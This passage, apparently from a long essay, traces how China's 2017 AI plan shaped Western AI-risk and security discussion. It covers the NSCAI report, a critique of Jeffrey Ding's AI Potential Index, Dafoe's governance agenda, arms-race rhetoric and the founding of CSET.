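Fu Ying, a senior Chinese legislator and former diplomat, had told a conference in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. An official told Allen privately that AI might "lower the threshold of military action", because governments would risk fewer casualties by attacking. A scholar at a PLA think tank supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics, though he thought it would be uniquely difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. In September a white paper from an influential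 government think tank urged China to avoid arms races. The 2017 plan does not discuss the subject, apart from a general promise to cooperate on international rules.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Fu was speaking at an international forum, and Allen notes that she played an important role in advancing Chinese interests with American think tanks. One section of the white paper summarizes a 2017 report on AI and national security that Allen co-wrote, so part of the Chinese concern may have come from American writing. The private remarks are harder to explain as publicity, although the speakers knew they were talking to an American analyst.

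Some Chinese conduct cast doubt on the country's stated concern about an arms race. At a military forum in October 2018, Zeng Yi, an executive at one of China's largest defense companies, predicted that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting". A Chinese manufacturer had sold the United Arab Emirates an armed drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes. At the United Nations, China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He considered this the best evidence that China was insincere. Still, he pointed out that governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, which seems right because fear of a rival's weapons is a common reason for building one's own.

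Allen found talk of a race in China's civilian AI policy as well. A Tsinghua University study described "a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. It counted 977 top AI experts in China, compared with 5,518 in the United States. Allen judged that by mid-2018 China's leaders believed they had already met the plan's 2020 goal of joining the leading group of countries. But Chinese officials and executives told him they worried about relying on foreign chips and software.

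### The National Security Commission

Schmidt and Work later had a chance to turn their advice into official recommendations as chair and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. The commission released its final report on 1 March 2021, and CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed it the same day.

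In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as "the world's AI leader within a decade". The NSCAI's summary of its *Chapter 9* gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming "the leading center of AI innovation" in the coming decade. Both texts are close to the plan's 2030 goal in wording and date, but neither mentions the plan or the year. The commission referred only to a "constellation of AI plans" for ministries, universities and companies.

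The commission was more careful than Schmidt had been in his 2017 speech. It wrote that China had the ambition and a chance to take the lead, and acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes another passage, in which the commission warned that China could take the lead "if current trends do not change". The commission also had evidence beyond Chinese plans, including research papers, investment and advances in facial recognition. But like Schmidt, it shifted the comparison from China's place in the world to China's place relative to the United States.

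Many of the commission's remedies had already been proposed in 2017. Work's idea of a reserve corps reappeared as a civilian National Reserve, and Schmidt's reference to highways reappeared as an appeal to Eisenhower's $10 billion highway program. The commission again asked for a national strategy and easier immigration for skilled people. It also proposed spending $40 billion to expand AI research and perhaps $35 billion on American chip manufacturing. The overlap suggests that the Chinese plan mainly made existing proposals seem urgent.

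Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. But their commission, NSCAI, rejected a Chinese-style five-year plan and military-civil fusion for the United States, and recommended regular high-level talks with Beijing on emerging technologies. The letter and the chapter summary describe a competition over economic strength, military power and political values, and neither mentions AGI.

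## Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, gave AI risk strategists a long study of Chinese AI policy from one of their own institutes. Jeffrey Ding wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Ding, who grew up in Iowa, was a Rhodes scholar studying international relations at Oxford and could read the Chinese sources.

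Fifteen people commented on Ding's drafts, including both AI risk strategists such as Dafoe, Toner and Brian Tse and China specialists such as Kania. Ding especially thanks Danit Gal, whose feedback led him to rewrite significant parts.

Ding rejected four beliefs as myths: that the 2017 plan began China's AI planning, that the central government runs Chinese AI from the top, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety. He did not dispute that China wanted to lead the world in AI.

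### Earlier plans and competing interests

Besides the Internet+ plan and the megaproject, Ding points to a State Council plan for emerging industries that listed AI sixth among 69 tasks, behind tasks such as rural broadband and big data. A robotics plan from April 2016 aimed to produce 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. Ding also compares AI with biotechnology, which the government had promoted in much the same way since the 1980s, with a coordinating center, national laboratories and about 1.5 billion RMB from its main science program between 1986 and 2000. The results in basic research were modest. Of the new molecules discovered from 2007 to 2015, 2.5 percent came from China and 56.3 percent from the United States.

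The biotechnology case shows that a Chinese national plan can last for decades without producing world leadership, but not that the 2017 plan was routine. Ding thought the plan "definitively signals" a national focus on AI, and the government had added AI to its list of megaprojects seven months after choosing the other fifteen.

Chinese writers also thought they were following others. A 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government think tank called the United States the "forerunner" in AI and described China as moving from "running after" to "setting the pace". Ding returned to this in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said Western observers believed that China had taken the lead by issuing a national strategy, while Chinese strategists believed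 they were behind because of the Obama reports and Japan's plans for robotics.

Ding argues that Chinese AI was not a single state project by describing the rivalry among ministries and comparing public and private funding. Local governments and state-owned companies had set up "guidance funds", which invest public money alongside private capital. In 2016 these funds set out to raise 3.3 trillion RMB ($500 billion), compared with the 2.2 trillion RMB that private venture funds raised. But the guidance funds had put only a little over $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, and none of the 911 funds had yet sold a stake at a profit. By contrast, Alibaba alone announced $15 billion for research in October 2017.

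The state still had ways to influence the companies. More than 35 technology firms had created Communist Party committees, and regulators were discussing taking 1 percent stakes that would come with board seats. In a talk that Wiblin and Harris include with their interview, Ding gave the example of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that had followed its commercial interest and voted for a 5G standard backed by the American company Qualcomm. When the vote leaked and caused an uproar in China, Lenovo apologized publicly and denied having voted against Huawei.

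### The AI Potential Index

Ding answered the claim that China was winning with his AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four "drivers" of AI development, found one or more measures for each, and averaged them with equal weight. All the figures below are percentages of the world total.

| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
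|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing for makers of reprogrammable chips (2017) | 4 and 7.6, average 5.8 | 50 and 42.4, average 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 13.1 and 20.5, average 16.8 | 26.2 and 48.4, average 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | AI companies (2017); investment (2012–2016); start-up funding (2017) | 23, 6.6 and 48, average 25.9 | 42, 43.4 and 38, average 41.1 |
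| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China's four scores add up to 68.5 and America's to 130.1, so China had about half of America's potential on Ding's index. China led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, argued that this lead would be decisive because data was the "primary means of production" for AI. Ding used the index to test how much more important data would have to be for Lu to be right.

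Suppose data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the two countries are equal when

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.2. Data would then make up almost two-thirds of the index, and both countries would score between 18 and 19. Ding reports that data would have to be "over four times" as important, which is true but understates the ratio. He multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by the same factor, and found that *x* was about 2.29. Because *x* was more than two, he concluded that the ratio was more than four. The exact ratio is *x* squared, which is again about 5.2.

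The measure of data is the weakest part of the index. Ding used mobile phones as a proxy because he could not find figures for America's share of the world's data. The American figure of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population, so it evidently counts subscriptions. The number of phones in a country also has little to do with the data needed for self-driving cars or medical imaging. Toner pointed out to Ding that future algorithms might need less data collected in advance. Without the data measure, China scores about 16 and the United States about 42, a much larger American lead than in the full index.

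The index barely measures computing power. Its hardware scores reflect who makes chips, but a company can train AI on chips that someone else made. Ding wrote that graphics processors were the best chips for training AI, and that four of America's top ten chip companies specialized in them, compared with none of China's, yet he measured investment in a different type of chip. He also left out supercomputers because their value for AI was uncertain, although Brundage and Dafoe had suggested to him that large facilities with many connected processors might become important. They were right, since developers now train the leading models on huge clusters of chips. In June 2017, China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168. Adding those shares to the hardware scores would move China up to about 19 and the United States down to about 31. The United States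 would still lead, but traditional supercomputers are a poor guide to who could build an AI cluster.

Another problem is that averaging lets one driver make up for the lack of another. A country with all the world's data but no chips, researchers or companies would score 25, well above China. Some of the underlying numbers were also very uncertain. Ding used an estimate of $2.6 billion for investment in Chinese AI companies, but another source he cites gives $9.6 billion.

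The index therefore supports the limited conclusion that China was behind the United States on most of what analysts could count in 2017. This holds under several reasonable changes to the method, but the "about half" figure is much less reliable. Ding called the index a "first-cut" and warned readers to look at relative sizes rather than specific numbers.

A comparison of capabilities also can't show whether there is a race. Ding thought it reasonable to suppose that China saw AI partly as a competition with the United States, but he emphasized how closely the two countries' industries were connected. American-backed investments in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017, and Chinese-backed investments in American ones rose from 19 to 31. The South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *China’s AI Superpower Dream with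 Jeffrey Ding*, he argued that "arms race" was the wrong comparison because the Cold War powers could count each other's missiles, and AI has no such unit. His objection to the metaphor is fair, but governments can still compete dangerously over something they can't count, and uncertainty about a rival's strength may make them more fearful.

### Safety discussions and AGI

Ding's evidence that Chinese experts were discussing AI safety came mainly from the 2017 Tencent book. One chapter explains the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a January 2017 conference in California on the long-term future of AI, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for the technology. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate an international engineering body's guidelines on ethical design. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people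 should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively. The head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems early.

Most of this concerned law and ethics rather than loss of control over very capable machines. The book also presented leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to take the "strategic high ground". Ding saw the same ambition in technical standards. A Huawei executive had become chair of a new international committee on AI standards, which was to hold its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

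Chinese institutions were almost absent from the meetings that AI risk strategists attended. Of more than 150 people at Asilomar, one worked for a Chinese institution: Andrew Ng of Baidu, who had left the company by the time Ding wrote. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the conference, had funded 37 AI safety researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at a Chinese institution, the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Ding credits Tse with these points. They show that the two communities had little contact, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers thought, because attendance depends on invitations, language and personal networks.

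Ding blamed part of the misunderstanding on language, since leading Chinese researchers read English but few Western ones read Chinese. He explains in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that he tries to correct this with his weekly newsletter, ChinAI, which publishes translations of Chinese scholars and bloggers. He found an essay by Zhou Zhihua, who runs a prominent AI laboratory at Nanjing University, arguing that researchers should not touch "strong AI" under any circumstances. He also found the work of Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher who had written about the long-term dangers of superintelligence. Ding once called Zhao the "Nick Bostrom of China" in the newsletter, after the Oxford philosopher, and later admitted that the label was mostly a headline to attract readers.

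Ding mentioned AGI only briefly in the 2018 report, as one of the risks that experts had described, and did not present the 2017 plan as an AGI program. But AGI was one reason for the index. In the talk that Wiblin and Harris include, he explained that the index was meant to suggest what a country might achieve if it devoted all its resources to advanced AI or to "an artificial general intelligence agent".

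The Future of Life Institute asked Ding in 2019 whether China had research programs aimed at AGI. He replied that it depended on the definition. The researcher Seth Baum had counted six AGI projects in China. Tencent and the chip company Horizon Robotics both listed AGI among their aims, and laboratories at the Chinese Academy of Sciences were probably working on brain-inspired approaches. Ding thought none of them was close to the level of DeepMind or OpenAI. His judgment was informed, but it concerned 2019 and is weak evidence about Chinese laboratories today. His reply does show that some Chinese organizations had AGI as a goal within two years of the plan, although he did not trace that goal to the State Council.

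He also found the plan's line about "robot alienation" relevant to AGI safety. Depending on how one reads it, he said, the drafters may have anticipated the problems that could arise if the goals of people and AI systems diverge.

### Economic growth as the main motive

Ding called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI. He cited the PwC growth forecast that Kania also used and a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over 51 percent of work activities in China, more than in any other country. With an aging population, China needed higher productivity to keep its economy growing.

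These estimates show that China had a lot to gain, but not what its leaders wanted. Ding also notes that Xi Jinping mentioned AI as a way to raise productivity at the October 2017 Party Congress. In the same speech, Xi told the military to speed up its use of intelligent systems. Ding gave better evidence in the 2019 interview, pointing to the many manufacturing terms in the plan. Chinese leaders feared the "middle-income trap", in which wages become too high for cheap manufacturing before a country can compete in more advanced industries. The plan's long passages on factories, farms and logistics fit that concern well.

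Ding relied heavily on Kania when discussing military use. He found limited material evidence that China was militarizing AI, and noted that most Chinese academic writing on the subject discussed American military research. He still thought AI might eventually give a country a decisive military advantage. The word "immediate" in his claim about motive therefore matters, because it leaves open what the Chinese state might do with more capable systems later.

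### What Ding revised

In June 2019, Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission had asked him to assess China's AI capabilities, and this time he made several comparisons instead of giving each country a single score. He told the Future of Life Institute two months later that he had compared scientific inputs and outputs, then the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and then individual fields such as computer vision.

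The results were more uneven than the index suggested. China published about 900 patents on facial recognition in 2017, while the United States published fewer than 150. Chinese companies also had an advantage in processing the Chinese language. American companies led in self-driving cars and had developed two-thirds of the open-source software that others used to build AI systems. From 2003 to 2015, the United States filed more than seven times as many military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems as China did. Ding concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States.

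By the end of 2019, Ding was openly critical of the index. He told Wiblin and Harris that there had been some debate at the Centre for the Governance of AI over whether to publish it, and in his talk he said that it was "not a good approximation". He thought he had treated AI as one thing when it is many. But the simple figure was hard to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer took it to mean that China was about half as capable as America on every driver, when China's hardware score was an eighth of America's and its data score was more than three times America's. The 80,000 Hours page that contains Ding's criticism still introduces the index with the claim that China has about half of America's capabilities.

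Ding also thought he had paid too much attention to the central government. He had been new to the field and had read mostly about national policy. He said that if he rewrote the report, he would look more at cities and at companies such as iFlytek. That would have strengthened his case against the belief in top-down control, since the report spends many pages on what Beijing wanted.

Ding more broadly criticized "techno-nationalism", which he divided into three beliefs: that technology drives competition between states, that a country needs some technological independence, and that the nation is the main unit that matters. He thought each belief was sometimes useful but easy to exaggerate. The view that AI development is a race between states depends heavily on the third belief. Ding's examples of companies that operate across borders and pursue their own interests are good reasons to doubt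 that belief, although governments have since gained more control over chips and investment.

Ding argued that China was worth studying even if its abilities were overstated, because powerful people would use it as a "bogeyman" to justify what they already wanted. A leaked White House memo had cited China's lead in AI as a reason to centralize America's 5G network, without really connecting the two. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for congressional testimony included the argument that breaking up large technology companies would help China. Schmidt's use of the 2017 plan to support more research funding and easier immigration follows the same pattern. Ding made a related case against the arms-race framing in a 2018 article with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner.

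### Inventing technology and spreading it

In his later work, Ding focused less on who makes breakthroughs and more on who puts them to use. He had already told the Future of Life Institute that countries were competing mainly to absorb AI and spread it through their economies. He developed this idea into a theory of how great powers rise, set out in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

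The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Ding argues that these technologies raise productivity only after they have spread widely, which takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers who know how to use them. Other scholars often explain a country's rise by its control of new, fast-growing industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in such industries, including chemicals, but Ding gives more weight to American machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

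Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testified that the Soviet Union had the same weakness, which had led foreigners to overestimate the country. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries, into two groups. A lower number is a better rank.

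| Average world rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation (for example, top universities and corporate research spending) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion (for example, links between businesses and universities) | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked close to the United States in innovation but about twenty places behind it in diffusion. Chinese consumers had adopted mobile payments quickly, but businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing, industrial robots and smart sensors. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 in the United States.

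These figures are better than the 2018 index because they measure something specific, but they still depend on Ding's choice of indicators. By his method, the United States also ranks lower in diffusion than in innovation, though by 15 places rather than 33. Some of the data were old, such as a ranking from a 2017 report that puts China 83rd in the world for access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. The host of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* later asked him whether China's strong technology companies and new enthusiasm for open source might be closing the gap.

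If Ding's diffusion argument is right, the 2017 plan's long lists of uses for AI in hospitals, farms and factories matter more to China's economic power than the 2030 goal, and they depend on spreading technology through the economy, which China has been worst at. The plan's education proposals matter for the same reason. China's education ministry approved an AI major in 2018, and universities adopted it quickly. In a February 2021 survey of students and others in computer vision, 7 percent of respondents had taken the major. Ding thought it was too early to judge the results.

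Ding has applied similar reasoning to military-civil fusion, which many American analysts regard as a Chinese advantage. In a working paper, he measures how far the military and civilian sectors share research, technology, facilities and investment, and finds China well behind the United States. He notes that Chinese analysts also see a large gap.

For strategists concerned about AGI, the problem with Ding's theory is its assumption that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. A system that could do most cognitive work might take over much of the engineering and training that made earlier technologies slow to adopt. The country that built it first could then gain a large advantage before others caught up, and invention would matter more than Ding's historical cases suggest. Ding has not claimed otherwise, and in September 2023 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument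 was about long-term economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security (Ding, 2023).

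## How the plan entered AI safety research, funding and careers

Most of Ding's colleagues wrote about China more briefly than he did. Between late 2017 and early 2019, AI risk strategists and people close to them wrote a paper on race rhetoric, a research agenda, a reading list, a review of a popular book, and career advice, and made a $55 million grant for a new think tank. Several of these mentioned China's goal of leading in AI, but few referred to the plan itself.

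### Race talk and real races

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) within four months of the plan's release. They observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race, and that this language partly reflected real changes in strategy. Their abstract gives two examples: companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and countries such as China were announcing "ambitious goals" for leading the world in AI. The abstract doesn't name the plan, though it was the obvious example. They used the goal cautiously, as evidence of what a government had announced.

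Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the story of an AI race from an actual competition to build AI, because each carries risks. They warned of competitors cutting corners on safety and governance, and of a greater chance of conflict. Thilo Hagendorff borrowed the distinction in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI. He thought the rhetoric could lead people to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them, and he expected it to reduce technical precautions and cooperation between research groups even without a real race.

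Hagendorff also wrote, citing a news site, that China "claims to be" the world leader in AI in 2030. This wording presents a target as a boast and changes the plan's "primary" to sole leadership. By 2019, a researcher could discuss the 2030 goal without consulting the plan itself.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. It expressed hope that researchers would find other ways to describe AI development that encouraged collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, has since become blunter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors, quotes him calling the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

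### Putin's remark

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how talk of a race could start a real one (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). A government that doesn't think AI is strategically important may still believe that another government does. It then has to worry about the risks the other might take, and may start preparing for a race that neither wanted.

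In early September 2017, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Elon Musk replied on Twitter a few days later, naming China first and then Russia, and said that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

Dafoe thought the world had made too much of Putin's comment. Putin seemed to have improvised it at a long televised event where he was congratulating Russian students on their science projects. It was not official policy or a summary of a military report. Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, which Dafoe compared to OpenAI's early position, but that part attracted much less attention.

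The Chinese plan is harder to dismiss in this way, since the Politburo Standing Committee approved it and ministries had to carry it out. But its drafters did not claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. Writers on security nonetheless began to link the plan to Putin's remark. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with the remark, describes his view as common in the world's capitals, and then lists China's 2030 goal among the national initiatives that followed. A reader could easily take the goal as an expression of Putin's belief, although China had announced it six weeks before he spoke. The essay itself argues that the "arms race" narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and creates new ones.

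The political scientist Michael Horowitz also began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin, then asked how long a lead in military AI would last. If armed forces can easily adapt commercial AI, the technology will spread quickly and the first to use it will gain little. If adapting it is hard, early leaders such as the United States and China could gain much more, and countries that fail to keep up could lose power. Leading by 2030 would therefore be worth much less if the technology spreads quickly.

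### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe finished the first draft of his research agenda on AI governance in July 2017, the month the plan came out, and published version 1.0 in August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) concentrated on extreme risks: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, very capable AI that does not share human values, and competition that gradually forces people to give up what they value. Dafoe thought a race between laboratories or countries would make the risk from AI that does not share human values much worse, because safety work takes time.

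His reasoning resembles the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which he cites, but he thought competitors might sacrifice transparency and democracy as well as safety. If advanced AI is safe only when its developers are very cautious before they deploy it, a race will push them to be less cautious than they should be.

Dafoe asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. If so, he wrote, it would "arguably be preferable" for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. The same concern for safety can therefore support either cooperating with China or keeping technology from it, depending on how likely a race already is.

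Dafoe discussed China in several passages of the agenda. He mentioned Western fears that China was using access to its market to extract technical knowledge from foreign companies, and cited an August 2017 New York Times article about an American technology company's work there. He asked how much China gained from its ability to direct a large economy, collect citizens' data and exclude competitors. He also wrote that China and the West had a "relatively cooperative relationship" by the standards of earlier arms races. He gave no source for the last two points, and he didn't cite the plan in his sections on international economics and security, where it would have been most relevant.

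His question about whether AI would come to be seen as the "commanding heights" of the modern economy is not good evidence that he borrowed from the Chinese plan, which uses the same expression. The phrase goes back to Lenin and is common in writing on economic policy.

Dafoe also did not treat the plan as the event that started a race. In a footnote about what might shock the public into one, published more than a year after the plan's release, he called AlphaGo the closest thing so far to a "Sputnik moment", mostly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where Go is esteemed.

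The agenda leaves open who the main competitors would be. Its opening scenario involves a company-like AI laboratory that leads the field and believes it could develop superhuman capabilities in 6 to 24 months. States appear as possible regulators, owners and rivals. Dafoe asked how things would differ if the leading team were a state, and how much it mattered whether the leader was in the United States or China. In the 80,000 Hours interview he again talked about companies, saying that China had shut out American firms and built up its own "AI champions". He worried that other countries might turn to economic nationalism too.

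Dafoe listed six conditions that would make international cooperation on advanced AI easier. He thought AI did badly on four of them, because governments would find it hard to agree on what counts as compliance and to check it, would risk a great deal if others cheated, and would be tempted to cheat themselves. He was more hopeful about the other two, because governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival, and relations between China and the West were still fairly good. His proposed institutions ranged from an agency that sets safety standards to one that controls the most dangerous AI itself, modeled on the failed American proposals of 1946 for atomic energy. His optimism about relations with China has held up worst, because the American and Chinese governments have since spent much of their time restricting each other's technology companies.

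### The plan on a reading list

Dafoe's agenda recommends *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018), a reading list that Remco Zwetsloot compiled in July 2018 after running a two-week research workshop at Yale. Its introductory readings on China start with the plan, in DigiChina's translation, followed by a US Congressional Research Service report, Ding's report and Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*. This is the clearest link between the text of the plan and the training of new AI risk strategists.

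The plan was one of dozens of readings in that training, most of them about arms control, bargaining and the history of military competition. Zwetsloot advised newcomers that they could skip the part on national strategies at first. He also warned that his list was heavily skewed toward a Western perspective.

He could recommend only three papers on the idea of an AI race, and he thought none of them went very deep. They were the paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from 2016, a year before the Chinese plan. According to the article's title, it was already too late to stop the AI arms race.

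### The reply to *AI Superpowers*

Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* took the argument about China to a much larger audience. Lee had led Google China and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia before founding a venture capital firm. He predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and using AI. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed the book in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018.

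Lee based his case on two changes. He thought deep learning had been the one great breakthrough, so most of the difficult research was finished and success would now depend on entrepreneurs who could turn the technology into products. He also thought that once a country had enough engineers and computing power, data had become more important than elite researchers. China had fierce entrepreneurs and more internet users than the United States and Europe combined.

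The reviewers argued that deep learning came from many small and medium-sized advances, not a single breakthrough. Researchers had laid its foundations decades earlier and were still improving it. The reviewers therefore expected laboratories doing basic research to keep finding things that product companies could not, and Lee himself accepted that the United States was far ahead in such research. The large language models of the following years support the reviewers on this point.

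They also doubted the comparison between data and oil that Lee implied when he called China the "Saudi Arabia of data". Data about Chinese shoppers helps predict what they want, but is much less useful for building a weapon. Even Tencent struggled to combine its own departments' data, according to people inside the company. Ding's index, which counted phones, could not reflect this problem.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors also thought Lee was too generous to Chinese state planning. They wrote that the country's "overhyped government plans usually under-deliver", and gave the example of the $150 billion semiconductor fund that Allen and Kania had used to show China's advantage. By the reviewers' figures, the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor business in 2017 alone. Allen later gave a higher figure for the fund's investment,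 but it was still far below $150 billion. The reviewers added that Chinese megaprojects had often diverted money from good laboratories to ones with better political connections. Their argument applies directly to the 2017 plan, which set output targets but had no budget.

In the review, however, they never mentioned the plan by name, and they gave its three dates only by quoting Schmidt's 2017 speech. They knew the text, since Zwetsloot had assigned it to students and Ding had written a report on it. They were probably addressing an American debate in which Schmidt's version was better known. A reader would not learn from the review that the dates came from a State Council document, or that Schmidt had made the targets sound stronger.

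Lee feared mass unemployment and inequality, and estimated that machines could take over 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within two decades. He did not present the contest as a race to AGI, and he warned against the language of an arms race. The reviewers thought the warning came too late in a book with such a title, and pointed to a headline in The Economist that summarized the book's message as "China will prevail". They feared that a Cold War mindset would lead militaries to deploy unreliable weapons or spread dangerous capabilities. But they did not oppose all competition, and favored more research funding and measures against illicit technology transfer.

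According to the review, Google searches for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. Google's counts are rough. They are evidence that the phrase spread, but not of which event spread it, because AlphaGo, the plan, Putin's remark and Schmidt's speech all fell within that period.

### Advice to specialize in China

Many readers of 80,000 Hours belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (2018), Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse announced that the organization was adding "China specialists" to its list of priority careers. They argued that China was becoming more important to problems such as biosecurity, nuclear security and factory farming, and that few people in the movement knew much about it. They suggested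 research, government work, and advising Western groups on working with Chinese counterparts.

The main text of *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, 80,000 Hours' version of this advice, opens with the plan: "Last summer, China unveiled a plan". But the reasons for the recommendation were broader than AI, and some were practical. Demand for specialists came partly from existing contacts with China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the work on AI risk, had recently funded several organizations active in China, and representatives of many AI risk groups had attended conferences there. Todd and Tse wrote that these groups struggled to find people who understood both effective altruism and China.

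Allen and Kania concluded from the plan that the United States should carry out a strategy of its own, while 80,000 Hours saw a need for people who could help China and the West coordinate. 80,000 Hours later narrowed its advice. Its *China-related AI safety and governance* recommends working on AI safety and governance in China or building mutual understanding between Chinese and Western organizations.

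Tse, who had supplied Ding's figures on Asilomar, gave a talk to an effective altruism audience while he was a policy affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute. The talk covered opportunities for China and the West to cooperate, and how the Chinese government and technology industry thought about the risks of AI. He began by citing the long period without nuclear war, the eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer as reasons to believe in international cooperation. He later founded Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing.

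### The founding of CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was large by the foundation's standards, and Georgetown called CSET the largest American center on AI and policy. The foundation already supported Dafoe's research group (Dafoe 2018, *GovAI Annual Report 2018*). Luke Muehlhauser, who had commented on Ding's report, investigated the CSET grant for the foundation and announced it on 28 February (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*).

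Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI, and thought the results would depend on how well their advisers understood the technology. It shared a concern of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that national security officials were too focused on technological superiority. Superior technology does not prevent accidents or harmful interactions between systems or countries, such as an arms race or a first strike by a country afraid of losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make these risks much worse.

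This argument doesn't mention China, though the page's descriptions of CSET's staff do. William Hannas had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA. Toner had left Open Philanthropy and lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's center. One of CSET's goals was to assess technology in "countries of interest" to American policymakers, which surely included China. The foundation probably thought about China more than its stated case suggests, especially since CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication and would have wanted to appear nonpartisan. But this doesn't show that the foundation was reacting to the 2017 plan.

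The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, gave a simpler reason in Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*. On AI, he said, "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He had run the US intelligence community's research agency and served on the National Security Commission on AI with Schmidt and Work. Open Philanthropy considered his leadership so important that it would have reconsidered its support if he left. It also worried that advice on such a new subject might be premature, and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to harmful regulation.

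Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET reported more than $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025, and by then it had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Its later work includes studies of Chinese research on AGI.

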